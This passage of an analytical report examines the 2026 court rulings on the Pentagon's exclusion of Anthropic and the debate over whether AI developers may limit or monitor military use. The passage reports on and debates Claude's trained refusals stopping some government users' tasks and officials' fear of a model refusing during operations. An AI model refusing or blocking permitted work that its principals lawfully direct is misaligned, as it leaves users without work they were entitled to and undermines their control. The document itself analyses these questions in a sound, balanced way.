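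Lin left the department free to choose another supplier and to end its dealings with Anthropic by ordinary means. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for defending its limits but did not require the military to accept them.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, had already seen the balance differently on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

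Fifteen outside groups or individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and one filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and civil liberties groups. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao nonetheless upheld the exclusion on 25 September.

Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, did not have to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" because the word does not appear in § 4713. He read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. Under those definitions, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the product to deny a function. Katsas was willing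 to believe that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions", but he held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. Claude's trained refusals had stopped some government users' tasks, and the dispute over an overseas operation had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Together these suggested that a company that disapproved of certain military uses might train its next model to refuse them.

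The evidence for this prediction is indirect. The best-documented refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, at a public health agency, and the restrictions on Claude Gov that the department objected to were in a contract. But § 4713 covers what a person "may" do, and the majority thought judges owed the department extra deference on national security, so a plausible worry about the next model was enough.

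Joel Thayer, who wrote the only outside brief for the government, made a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He complained that Lin's ruling overlooked the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who thinks a tool might refuse an order has to plan for that, even if it never happens. This is a good reason not to depend on such a vendor, but a weaker reason to call the vendor a security risk, because any product that sometimes fails creates the same uncertainty.

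On less intrusive measures, Bot Mutiny reported, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about the lack of advance notice, which the department had skipped by claiming urgency. The department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. The majority held that Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped, because it had by then made its case and failed. The judges also found no breach of due process, because the department's need to move quickly justified hearing from the company afterwards.

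The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion hurt the company. But it saw "no causal connection" between the two, according to a passage published by Reason, which hosts a blog by law professors. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had responded with an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas disapproved of the language in Hegseth's 27 February post but thought the post was mainly about that refusal, writing that "the nub of this dispute was contractual."

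### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. At the May hearing, she told Anthropic's lawyer that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of malice by the company, Axios reported.

Her dissent focused on the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list in the statute that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Judges often read a general word at the end of such a list as covering the same kind of thing as the words before it. Henderson concluded that the statute reaches only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and she found support in the bill's legislative history. Anthropic had not deceived anyone, and had openly told the department what it would not allow.

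She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor "willing and able to enforce" a restriction the department dislikes would present "a certainty" of manipulation rather than just a risk, as CCIA quoted her. Under that reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment, because she thought the statute did not authorise it.

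Two of Congress's word choices favour the majority. It attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where it had written "adversary" eight years earlier. But the majority's definitions cover a very wide range of ordinary products. A mapping program that stops working when its licence expires also denies a function by design, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to treat it as a national security risk. The Secretary must still find that excluding the product is necessary, but that requirement restrains him very little if judges almost always accept his finding.

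Frazier (2026) sided with Henderson in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the legislative record describes a different kind of threat from the one the majority identified using a dictionary.

### Where the rulings conflict

The courts interpreted different statutes, so their definitions of a supply chain risk do not conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower wording of § 3252. Anthropic can therefore meet the other statute's broader definition without meeting the one in § 3252.

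The two courts disagree on why the government acted, although both considered the same public refusal on 26 February and the same angry post the next day. Lin emphasised that the refusal was public, while Katsas focused on the refusal itself.

The courts differed partly because they described the speech differently. The majority asked whether the department had punished Anthropic for its general advocacy of AI safety, and the timeline is good evidence that it had not. Lin asked whether officials had punished the company for taking this dispute public. An official could tolerate years of essays and still lose patience when a supplier criticised the department during a negotiation. The timeline is consistent with that, and Michael's complaints about the press support it.

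The courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a buyer worried about a contract term might plausibly want. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are much harder to explain as anything but punishment. She required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, whereas the majority described causation as something Anthropic had to prove.

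Lin and the majority disagree directly on due process. Lin found no urgency, while the majority found enough, although they were judging decisions that Hegseth made on the same day for the same reasons. Lin's position is stronger. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it could probably have spared a week or two to hear from the company first. It is also harder to persuade an official who has already decided, particularly one who has announced that "this decision is final".

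The two statutes have the same requirement on less intrusive measures, so their wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about it. The government's best argument was that Claude also reached the military through other companies' products, so contractors could still have built it into military software if the department had merely stopped buying it. The majority asked for less explanation than Lin, who replied that Michael had never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

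The courts' separate records, which differ on the overseas operation, may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

### What is in force, and the appeals

The § 4713 exclusion stands, so the department and its contractors have to keep Claude out of the work the exclusion covers. Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent order against the other measures. A company that makes parts for the Pentagon can therefore use Claude in its unrelated business, and the president's order no longer prevents the agencies that carried it out from buying Claude.

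On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of § 4713 gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It says he skipped the required notice and justified doing so with one sentence about urgency. It also says that the ruling gives an American company fewer safeguards than the court has given alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that the majority ignored the department's own statements about why it acted.

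Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the petition and have urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought one likely here. The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There is no public sign yet of a decision on the petition.

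If the full court takes the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges suspend it. Winning on notice alone might not help Anthropic much either. In *Hesai*, the court found the Pentagon had given the company too little process but left the designation in place while officials reconsidered.

The California case could go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The government appealed Lin's temporary order on 2 April, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After her final ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that too. Public reports do not make clear whether it has. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about the government's motives while the September decision stood, the Supreme Court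 would have a strong reason to step in.

### What the next vendor can expect

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, offers the Pentagon its model on condition that nobody uses it to search bulk commercial data about Americans. It explains why in a newspaper, and the Secretary of War is furious. Under the rulings so far, the Secretary's options are as follows.

| What the government does | Where Larkspur stands |
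|---|---|
| Buys a rival's model | Larkspur has no real complaint under either ruling |
| Excludes Larkspur under § 4713 | Probably lawful under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if the Secretary makes the written findings |
| Excludes Larkspur under § 3252 | Unlawful on Lin's reading, unless there is some reason to suspect covert sabotage |
| Orders military contractors to stop all business with Larkspur | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allows it |
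| Orders every agency to drop Larkspur because of the newspaper article | Unlawful retaliation under Lin's ruling |

A well-advised Secretary would choose § 4713 because its definition is broader and any challenge has to go to the court that has already upheld its use against Anthropic. Lin's reading of § 3252 may therefore have little practical effect. Her First Amendment ruling could matter more, since it would help a company facing a boycott or a ban across the government, but other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision.

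Speaking to the newspaper helps Larkspur under Lin's ruling, because a company that kept quiet would have no public speech for the government to punish. It makes little difference under the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The majority there upheld the exclusion because Anthropic refused a term, and Larkspur would have refused one whether or not it told a reporter.

Larkspur would also have to consider how much business it could lose if the government labelled it a risk. After the government's announcements in February and March, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they all took permanent effect. An exclusion under § 4713 alone would do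 less damage, but a smaller company might not survive it.

Existing suppliers could also be at risk of exclusion. If OpenAI's filters can block military requests, the company can deny the department a function far more directly than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. Google is safer because it has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request. The department has no reason to exclude either company while it is satisfied with them, but if one later resisted a demand, officials could remind it of what happened to Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

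A vendor might reduce the danger by listing in advance everything its model will refuse and letting the department test for it. That would address the fear of hidden refusals, but the majority's definition covers open refusals too. A vendor may be safest if its restrictions appear only in its written terms. A company that sold ordinary mapping software with a ban on domestic surveillance could argue that it had not manipulated anything, because nothing in the program would stop a user from breaking the ban. A language model developer can't easily make that argument, because it trains its model to refuse some requests before the government has made any.

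## Should developers have a veto over military use, or a view of it?

Someone can sensibly support giving developers a veto over military use but not a view of it, or the reverse. A general might oppose letting a company block any mission but still want its engineers to know how the model failed. A developer might refuse to sell its model for surveillance without wanting to read secret prompts. In their dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon officials objected even to a question about how the military had used Claude. Anthropic defended two fixed limits, and there is no public sign that it asked to read the department's prompts.

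### Who should decide how the military uses force

The Pentagon's main argument is that it is undemocratic for a company to limit military use. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael said that Congress writes the laws and agencies write the regulations, and that no company may add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Later that month, according to McIntyre's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails*, he posted that the Pentagon wouldn't let a big technology company "decide Americans’ civil liberties". Axios reported that Hegseth told Amodei no company could object to individual use cases.

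Much of this is hard to dispute. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon a cabinet secretary or cut off funding. Officers who order an unlawful strike can be court-martialed. The public has no comparable power over Anthropic's chief executive.

Amodei agrees that the military should make military decisions. The democratic argument is therefore strongest against case-by-case approval, which Amodei says Anthropic never wanted. It is weaker against a use restriction, because a company that won't license its product for one purpose leaves the government free to pursue that purpose with other tools.

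Michael also treats the absence of a law as a decision by Congress to allow something, but Congress may not have decided. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it. And the department itself wrote one of the rules Michael relies on, the policy on autonomous weapons.

Small Wars Journal, a military affairs publication, criticises what legal scholars call "regulation by contract", in which procurement officers and companies settle the rules for AI in war between themselves. It argues that this lets one founder's conscience set the rules for the whole country. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's bans, but "any lawful use" is also a contract term that Congress did not vote for, so the objection favours legislation over either side's contract.

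Company rules can be as hard for the public to examine as military ones. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses to train Claude, but it told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). A company that says its limits protect democratic values should publish the ones that apply to the military.

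### What an executive doesn't know

A company executive who had to approve an operation would usually lack the facts to judge it. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm heading for a military base, moving too fast for a human to react. The executive wouldn't know what other defences the base had or whether friendly aircraft were nearby, and the drones would arrive before anyone could explain. Nobody in the dispute has publicly argued that a company should have the power to approve operations.

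A company sets a use restriction months in advance, so it doesn't need to know about individual operations, but it also can't foresee every case. Read literally, a ban on weapons that choose targets without a human would cover a gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

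Better contract wording could deal with much of this. A contract could allow the model to help destroy missiles and unmanned drones but not to choose human targets. SecurityWeek also reports that, according to Michael, the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. The department therefore seems to think it can draw such lines, and the disagreement is partly about whether a supplier may draw them too.

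### A refusal during an operation

Officials also worried that a supplier's limits could leave troops without a tool they depended on. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised they relied on Anthropic and could lose access. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford traces the fear to Google's departure from Project Maven, which he says left a justified belief that Silicon Valley would abandon the military when it was politically convenient.

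Mark Kelly, a senator and Navy combat veteran, challenged Michael on this at a subcommittee hearing. Kelly asked why the department was leaving Claude with troops in the war against Iran if it might refuse in the middle of a fight. Michael replied that the department had stopped all updates and frozen access through the cloud host, so nobody could change the model mid-battle. He said refusals could still be "built into the code", so the military was avoiding the uses that Anthropic's terms barred. The exchange appears in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, from Kelly's office.

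Michael's answer suggests that the danger is manageable, since the military can freeze a model and plan around known refusals. The remaining risk to troops is a good reason to test models thoroughly, keep a second supplier and require notice before a company leaves. But a ban on mass surveillance of Americans has little to do with whether soldiers survive a battle, so the risk to troops is a poor reason to reject one.

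Michael had a better case against broader limits. He told Kelly that Anthropic's terms barred using the model for battlefield management, targeting an enemy's military infrastructure, directing interceptions and developing weapons. Those restrictions would hinder ordinary military work. But he appears to have been describing older terms, since Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except its two bans.

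### Several suppliers and one military

If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, the military would have to track every list. An analyst who moved a half-finished task from one company's model to another's might break a rule without knowing it. The rules could also conflict in a system that combines several models.

This would be a nuisance, but armies have coped with worse. In Afghanistan, NATO commanders complained for years about dozens of "national caveats", the limits that allied governments placed on their own troops, but they worked around them. Software can also send a task to a model whose terms allow it. A common set of terms would be simpler, and OpenAI proposed roughly that when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every company.

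Wei and Shu make a more general argument, that a state must keep "decision sovereignty" over any military decision that AI supports. They define this as control over six things:

- which of a model's outputs may inform which actions;
- how the system divides tasks among models and reviewers;
- when a model's version changes;
- what the system refuses to do, and when it passes a case to someone more senior;
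- the logs and other records;
- final approval, especially for lethal force.

A supplier can weaken this control without meaning harm. It can write restrictions into its terms or the model's training, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It may also leave the military unable to tell why the model refused a request. The least obvious danger is that staff who use one model every day may gradually limit their requests to what it will do, until the military follows the supplier's policy out of habit.

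Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around a replaceable model. Their paper promotes their own design, and they keep some of its workings secret, but the general idea is sensible. It also makes a supplier's limits easier to accept. If a military can send a forbidden task to another company's model, the first company's refusal does it little harm. The argument for sovereignty was therefore stronger before the Pentagon brought in Claude's rivals.

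Their design also bars a model's output from directly triggering an attack, a rule much like Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons. They and Anthropic would disagree mainly about who should have authority over it.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recommends that governments use models whose weights they hold themselves, so that they can't lose access because of a vendor's policy, financial trouble or lack of cleared staff. But the Pentagon fought over Anthropic's terms even though it already had copies of Claude, partly because it would need newer models.

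### Why a developer might set limits

Amodei first argues that a developer knows where its model fails. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called Anthropic "a good judge of what our models can do reliably" and warned that an autonomous weapon might shoot civilians or its own side.

Neither Anthropic nor the military should be the sole judge of Claude's reliability. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in more ways than any one customer has, but the military knows the task better.

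Amodei accepts that a limit based on reliability should end once the model is reliable enough. He told CBS News that he wasn't categorically against fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to help prototype them in a closed test environment. He said the department wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

He had another objection to these weapons, which a better model wouldn't remove. Human soldiers can refuse a plainly criminal order. If one person or a small group commanded 10 million drones, there might be nobody in a position to refuse. This is a serious worry, but it concerns how a country controls its armed forces, and a software supplier has no special expertise in that.

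The argument about surveillance depends on gaps in the law. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe these gaps in a court brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They point to the lack of a statute against buying data without a warrant, intelligence agencies' narrow reading of the constitutional protections for such data, and weak enforcement of the protections that exist. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that a standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to gross violations of civil liberties.

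The Pentagon replied that existing law and policy already covered both uses, so neither limit needed to be in writing. "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS News. But if the department has no plans to do these things, a written promise would barely restrict it. Officials may have feared that signing would concede a supplier's right to set rules. Yet within days they signed OpenAI's amendment on commercially acquired data, so they were evidently willing to make some written promises.

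Amodei agreed that Congress should settle the matter in the long run but said that companies had to set limits until it did. His interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, pointed out that if the technology keeps moving faster than Congress, the company's temporary limit never ends. Amodei answered that there was "only catching up once", because the issues were few. That isn't very convincing, since a new ability could raise a new issue, and a company that has set two limits can set a third. His position would be stronger if the surveillance ban expired once Congress passed a law on the subject, even one that Anthropic disliked.

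The last argument, about complicity, is that people who build a tool may reasonably refuse to help with something they think is wrong, even if it is legal. Employees of rival AI companies signed open letters supporting Anthropic, and more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on its Gemini models, according to Fortune. Retired officers and former security officials also backed Anthropic in court, though someone can oppose the government's punishment of the company without thinking that developers should set limits.

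Conscience is a better reason for refusing to sell than for controlling what a buyer does afterwards. But the developer of a language model keeps supplying new versions after the sale, so it goes on contributing to whatever the customer does with them. If the government punishes companies over contract terms, some may stop selling to it altogether, as four technology trade associations warned in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

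The effect of a refusal depends on how many companies join it. The Pentagon can replace a single company with a competitor, but if every leading developer refused the same use, their refusal would work much like a law passed by people nobody elected. That looked possible for a moment in February, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic. But the other companies accepted versions of the lawful-use standard. When Kelly asked whether they had seen what happened to Anthropic and drawn the obvious lesson, Michael said "Absolutely not", and then made an exception for perhaps one company, OpenAI.

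### The comparison with arms makers

Hegseth told senators in April that Anthropic's terms were "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to a transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Kent had used a similar comparison with Amodei in February. Wildeford makes the same point about Raytheon's missiles and Lockheed Martin's planes and calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible".

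Hegseth's version is inaccurate because neither of Anthropic's bans named a target or a mission. Aircraft makers also set limits. *DisInfo 101*, on the blog flyingpenguin, objected to Kent's question because military aircraft come with technical documents that give limits such as the highest safe speed and the heaviest load. According to a study guide to another interview, *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, Amodei compares Anthropic to a manufacturer that tells customers what its aircraft can safely do.

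The comparison to a flight manual fits the ban on autonomous weapons fairly well. If Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, a warning against using it in such a weapon is much like a speed limit for an aircraft. The comparison doesn't fit the ban on mass surveillance, because Anthropic objects to that use partly on the grounds that Claude might be very good at it, and flight manuals don't forbid uses for that reason.

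Even the first ban goes further than a flight manual. An aircraft's limits are numbers that come from tests. The manufacturer supplies the data, but the US Air Force issues the manual as its own order, and a pilot may exceed a limit in an emergency. Anthropic wanted its limit in a contract that the Pentagon couldn't change alone. If the Pentagon followed its practice with aircraft, it would take the developer's warnings seriously and then write the rule itself.

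The comparison fails because a language model has so many uses. When Congress pays for a bomber, it knows roughly what the bomber is for, so the public has some control over its use from the start. An agency can buy a language model to summarise maintenance reports and use it the next day to assemble files on journalists. It doesn't need a new budget or contract, and nobody outside the agency would notice the change. Limiting the purposes a model can be used for gives the public some of the control that a bomber's design already provides.

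A developer also can't supply a neutral model. Unlike a missile, a language model always has a trained tendency to help with some requests and refuse others. The developer has to make some choices about what the model will do, even if it then adjusts them for a military customer. Michael seems to accept this. He told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications".

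Amodei drew a simpler distinction, that generals understand aircraft much better than they understand a new and fast-changing AI model. This is probably true for now, but it is at least as good a reason for training generals and testing models as for a supplier's ban.

Arms exports may be a closer comparison. When the United States sells weapons to another government, the buyer must agree to use them only for certain purposes, such as self-defence, and American officials may check where the weapons are. The buyer still commands its own forces, so a state can accept limits on use and a right to inspect without giving up control of its military, although the seller here is an elected government and not a company.

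### What a developer should be able to see

When a military aircraft crashes, investigators normally ask the manufacturer's engineers for help, but this doesn't give the manufacturer a say over the next mission. An AI developer has an equally good claim to know when its model has failed.

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, makes a model that confuses villages with similar names in very long lists. Analysts on a secret network catch the mistake twice and correct it, but Larkspur never hears about it, so the next version makes the same mistake, for the military and perhaps for an ambulance service as well. To fix it, Larkspur needs only a report that the model mixes up similar place names in long lists, with an invented example. The report can leave out which villages they were and why anyone was interested in them. The military would benefit from the fix as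 much as Larkspur would.

A developer has a different reason to look for misuse, since it otherwise has only the customer's word that its restrictions are being followed. Some harms would also be hard to detect from a few reported incidents. The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that flexible rules on AI use erode human judgment in ways that are hard to notice and harder to reverse. An officer who checked every AI recommendation in January might be approving them unread by June, and someone would have to compare records over time to see the change.

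The objections to letting a developer see prompts are stronger than the objections to letting it see failures. Prompts reveal both what analysts know and what they are trying to find out. A foreign spy agency that read a month of questions about one harbour would learn where the United States was looking and what it didn't yet know. Each additional person who can read the prompts is someone a spy could bribe or deceive. Clearances reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. Edward Snowden, who leaked a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013, was a contractor with a clearance.

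Knowing how the military uses its model can also be a burden for the company. Suppose a cleared reviewer at Larkspur sees a request to rank targets in a town, and a strike there later kills civilians. Larkspur can no longer say it didn't know. It also can't defend itself in public, because the facts are secret, and its other employees may assume the worst. A company that avoids finding out, as some understandably would, has still supplied the model, and its ignorance doesn't protect the people in the town.

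Officials also fear that a developer that can see each use will start to object to each one. Michael told Kelly that Anthropic's terms and its question about the Maduro raid had suggested that the company was "not a reliable partner". Kelly replied that leaders make worse decisions when they don't hear hard questions. He was drawing on experience inside the military and other government agencies, where people who ask a hard question usually still have to follow the order, whereas a supplier can leave. Even so, a question doesn't stop an operation, and a customer that treats questions as disloyalty will hear about fewer problems.

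A contract could give the developer a view of military use without letting that view become a veto. It could let the developer's cleared reviewers report suspected breaches of a short list of bans to a named official, and bar the company from suspending supply over anything else. The military would still have to trust the reviewers with its secrets. It could have someone other than the developer check for misuse, an option the next section covers, but it can't easily leave the developer out of reviewing failures, because the developer usually has to train the replacement model.

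This will matter more if military and commercial models diverge. Grogan predicts a permanent split, with a classified branch of AI that uses different data and that outsiders can't see or measure. Developers would then know less and less about how the military's versions behave. Unless the military reported failures to them, developers would also lose their best argument for setting limits, which is that they know where their models go wrong.

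## Who else could check classified uses, and how?

Several public bodies can lawfully see how the military uses a commercial model on a classified network, but none is known to have published a review of such use. Most were set up to check weapons, contracts or wiretaps, and a language model that helps an analyst search files doesn't clearly belong to any of those categories.

### Congress's committees

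The armed services committees oversee the military, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. Their cleared staff can read classified records. A committee can subpoena officials, cut a programme's funding or write a new law, so it has more power over misuse than any developer.

But a committee usually learns of a use only if an agency reports it or somebody complains, and it can seldom tell the public what it finds. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* acknowledges that secrecy keeps the two intelligence committees from disclosing many of their decisions on funding and policy. A developer might never learn that a committee had looked into a violation of its ban.

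A single member of Congress has much less power. In June, Senator Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the planned rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy and asked for answers by 26 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). They included how the new rules would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had been briefed. There is no public sign of a reply, and Hegseth had no legal duty to send one.

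Congress has therefore written some reporting duties into its annual defence bills. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list three that concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons:

- The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why.
- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
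- Since the bill for fiscal year 2026, it must send an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, naming the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

Under the third duty, if the department extends a waiver past the expected date, it doesn't have to tell anyone until the next annual report. Basumallik and colleagues warn that older waivers might not appear even there. All three duties cover only weapons, so the department could search purchased data on a million Americans without triggering any of them.

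### The Pentagon's own reviewers

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon goes through a second review before the military uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

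Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's weapons ban, holds the research post and so helps decide which autonomous weapons go ahead. He is hardly an independent reviewer, though that doesn't make him a careless one.

The directive exempts many systems from this senior review, including "semi-autonomous" weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. A language model that ranks vehicles for an officer to choose from would not normally be reviewed by the three officials.

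Military lawyers see more of everyday practice. They review new weapons for compliance with the law of war and advise commanders on particular strikes. An operations lawyer may be the only person outside the team using the model who knows what it contributed. The lawyer's advice doesn't bind the commander, and it covers the law, not a vendor's terms. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Their successors can still object to an unlawful use, but the removals may make them more reluctant to do so.

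The Pentagon's operational testing office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, to 46 people. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. At the same time, senators want to have it test autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt.

Congress has also ordered a more general check. A Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing AI models, including a process for submitting and approving uses, by June 2027. It must finish assessing the department's major AI systems by January 2028. This work might produce the first proper register of what the models do. But a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the mandatory assessment could miss a powerful model used by 40 targeting specialists. The models assessed in 2028 will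 also be several generations newer than those the dispute began over.

### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand logs, interview users and publish findings, but can only recommend changes. The Secretary may stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence if he thinks national security requires it, although Congress must then be told. A classified use of a language model could easily fall under that exception.

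President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others in January 2025. In September, a federal judge ruled that they had been dismissed unlawfully but did not reinstate them. The same month, Hegseth announced tighter rules for complaints to the military's inspectors general, including an end to anonymous ones. Ending anonymous complaints could matter a lot here, because an engineer reporting something seen on a secret network has good reason to stay anonymous.

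The office has examined military AI before. In 2022 it published an evaluation of how officials monitored Project Maven's contracts. The evaluation didn't set out to judge how the military used the software.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances and long experience with weapons programmes. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon's count of at least 685 AI projects left out classified ones. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. A congressional committee could ask GAO to check whether the Pentagon had kept to OpenAI's surveillance terms, but there is no public sign that one has.

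### The surveillance court and the privacy board

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges work mostly in secret, approves surveillance inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. It also approves the rules for searching messages collected under Section 702, a programme that targets foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The court could in principle set conditions on using a language model for these searches, but it relies heavily on the government to report its own mistakes.

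The surveillance court has no general authority over data the government buys, or over most collection abroad. It would therefore probably never see the use that worried Amodei most, searching commercial data about Americans.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files and publish what it learns, but its remit is counter-terrorism and it can't order a programme to stop. It held a public forum on AI in July 2024. Six months later President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. It isn't clear that the board has been able to open a new inquiry since.

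### What changed in 2026

The White House's June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance. That guidance had banned some uses and required agencies to keep a yearly inventory of high-impact ones. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the new memorandum as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements.

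It did order a replacement policy with reporting requirements by early September, as well as a classified annex. It also forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders accountable for obeying privacy law. But it creates no right enforceable in court, and no replacement policy appears to be public.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the drafts of this year's defence bill in both chambers of Congress as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. It would write the "human judgment" standard and the directive's review process into law. It would also require autonomous systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", which an auditor would need. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

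The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Most of the text came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and some came from another by Mark Kelly. The Coons bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the Secretary to sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment each needs to prevent harm to troops and civilians. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the testing office to publish its standards for AI in weapons. It would also require a report to the defence committees twice a year.

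The Senate draft is harder to judge on surveillance. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A ban can be both broad and unspecific. If this one doesn't mention purchased data or accidental collection, government lawyers will decide whether it covers them.

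The House draft would require less than the Senate's text and is much less detailed, though it is more detailed than the White House's order. It would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to preserve human command responsibility and include a way to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end a use of force.

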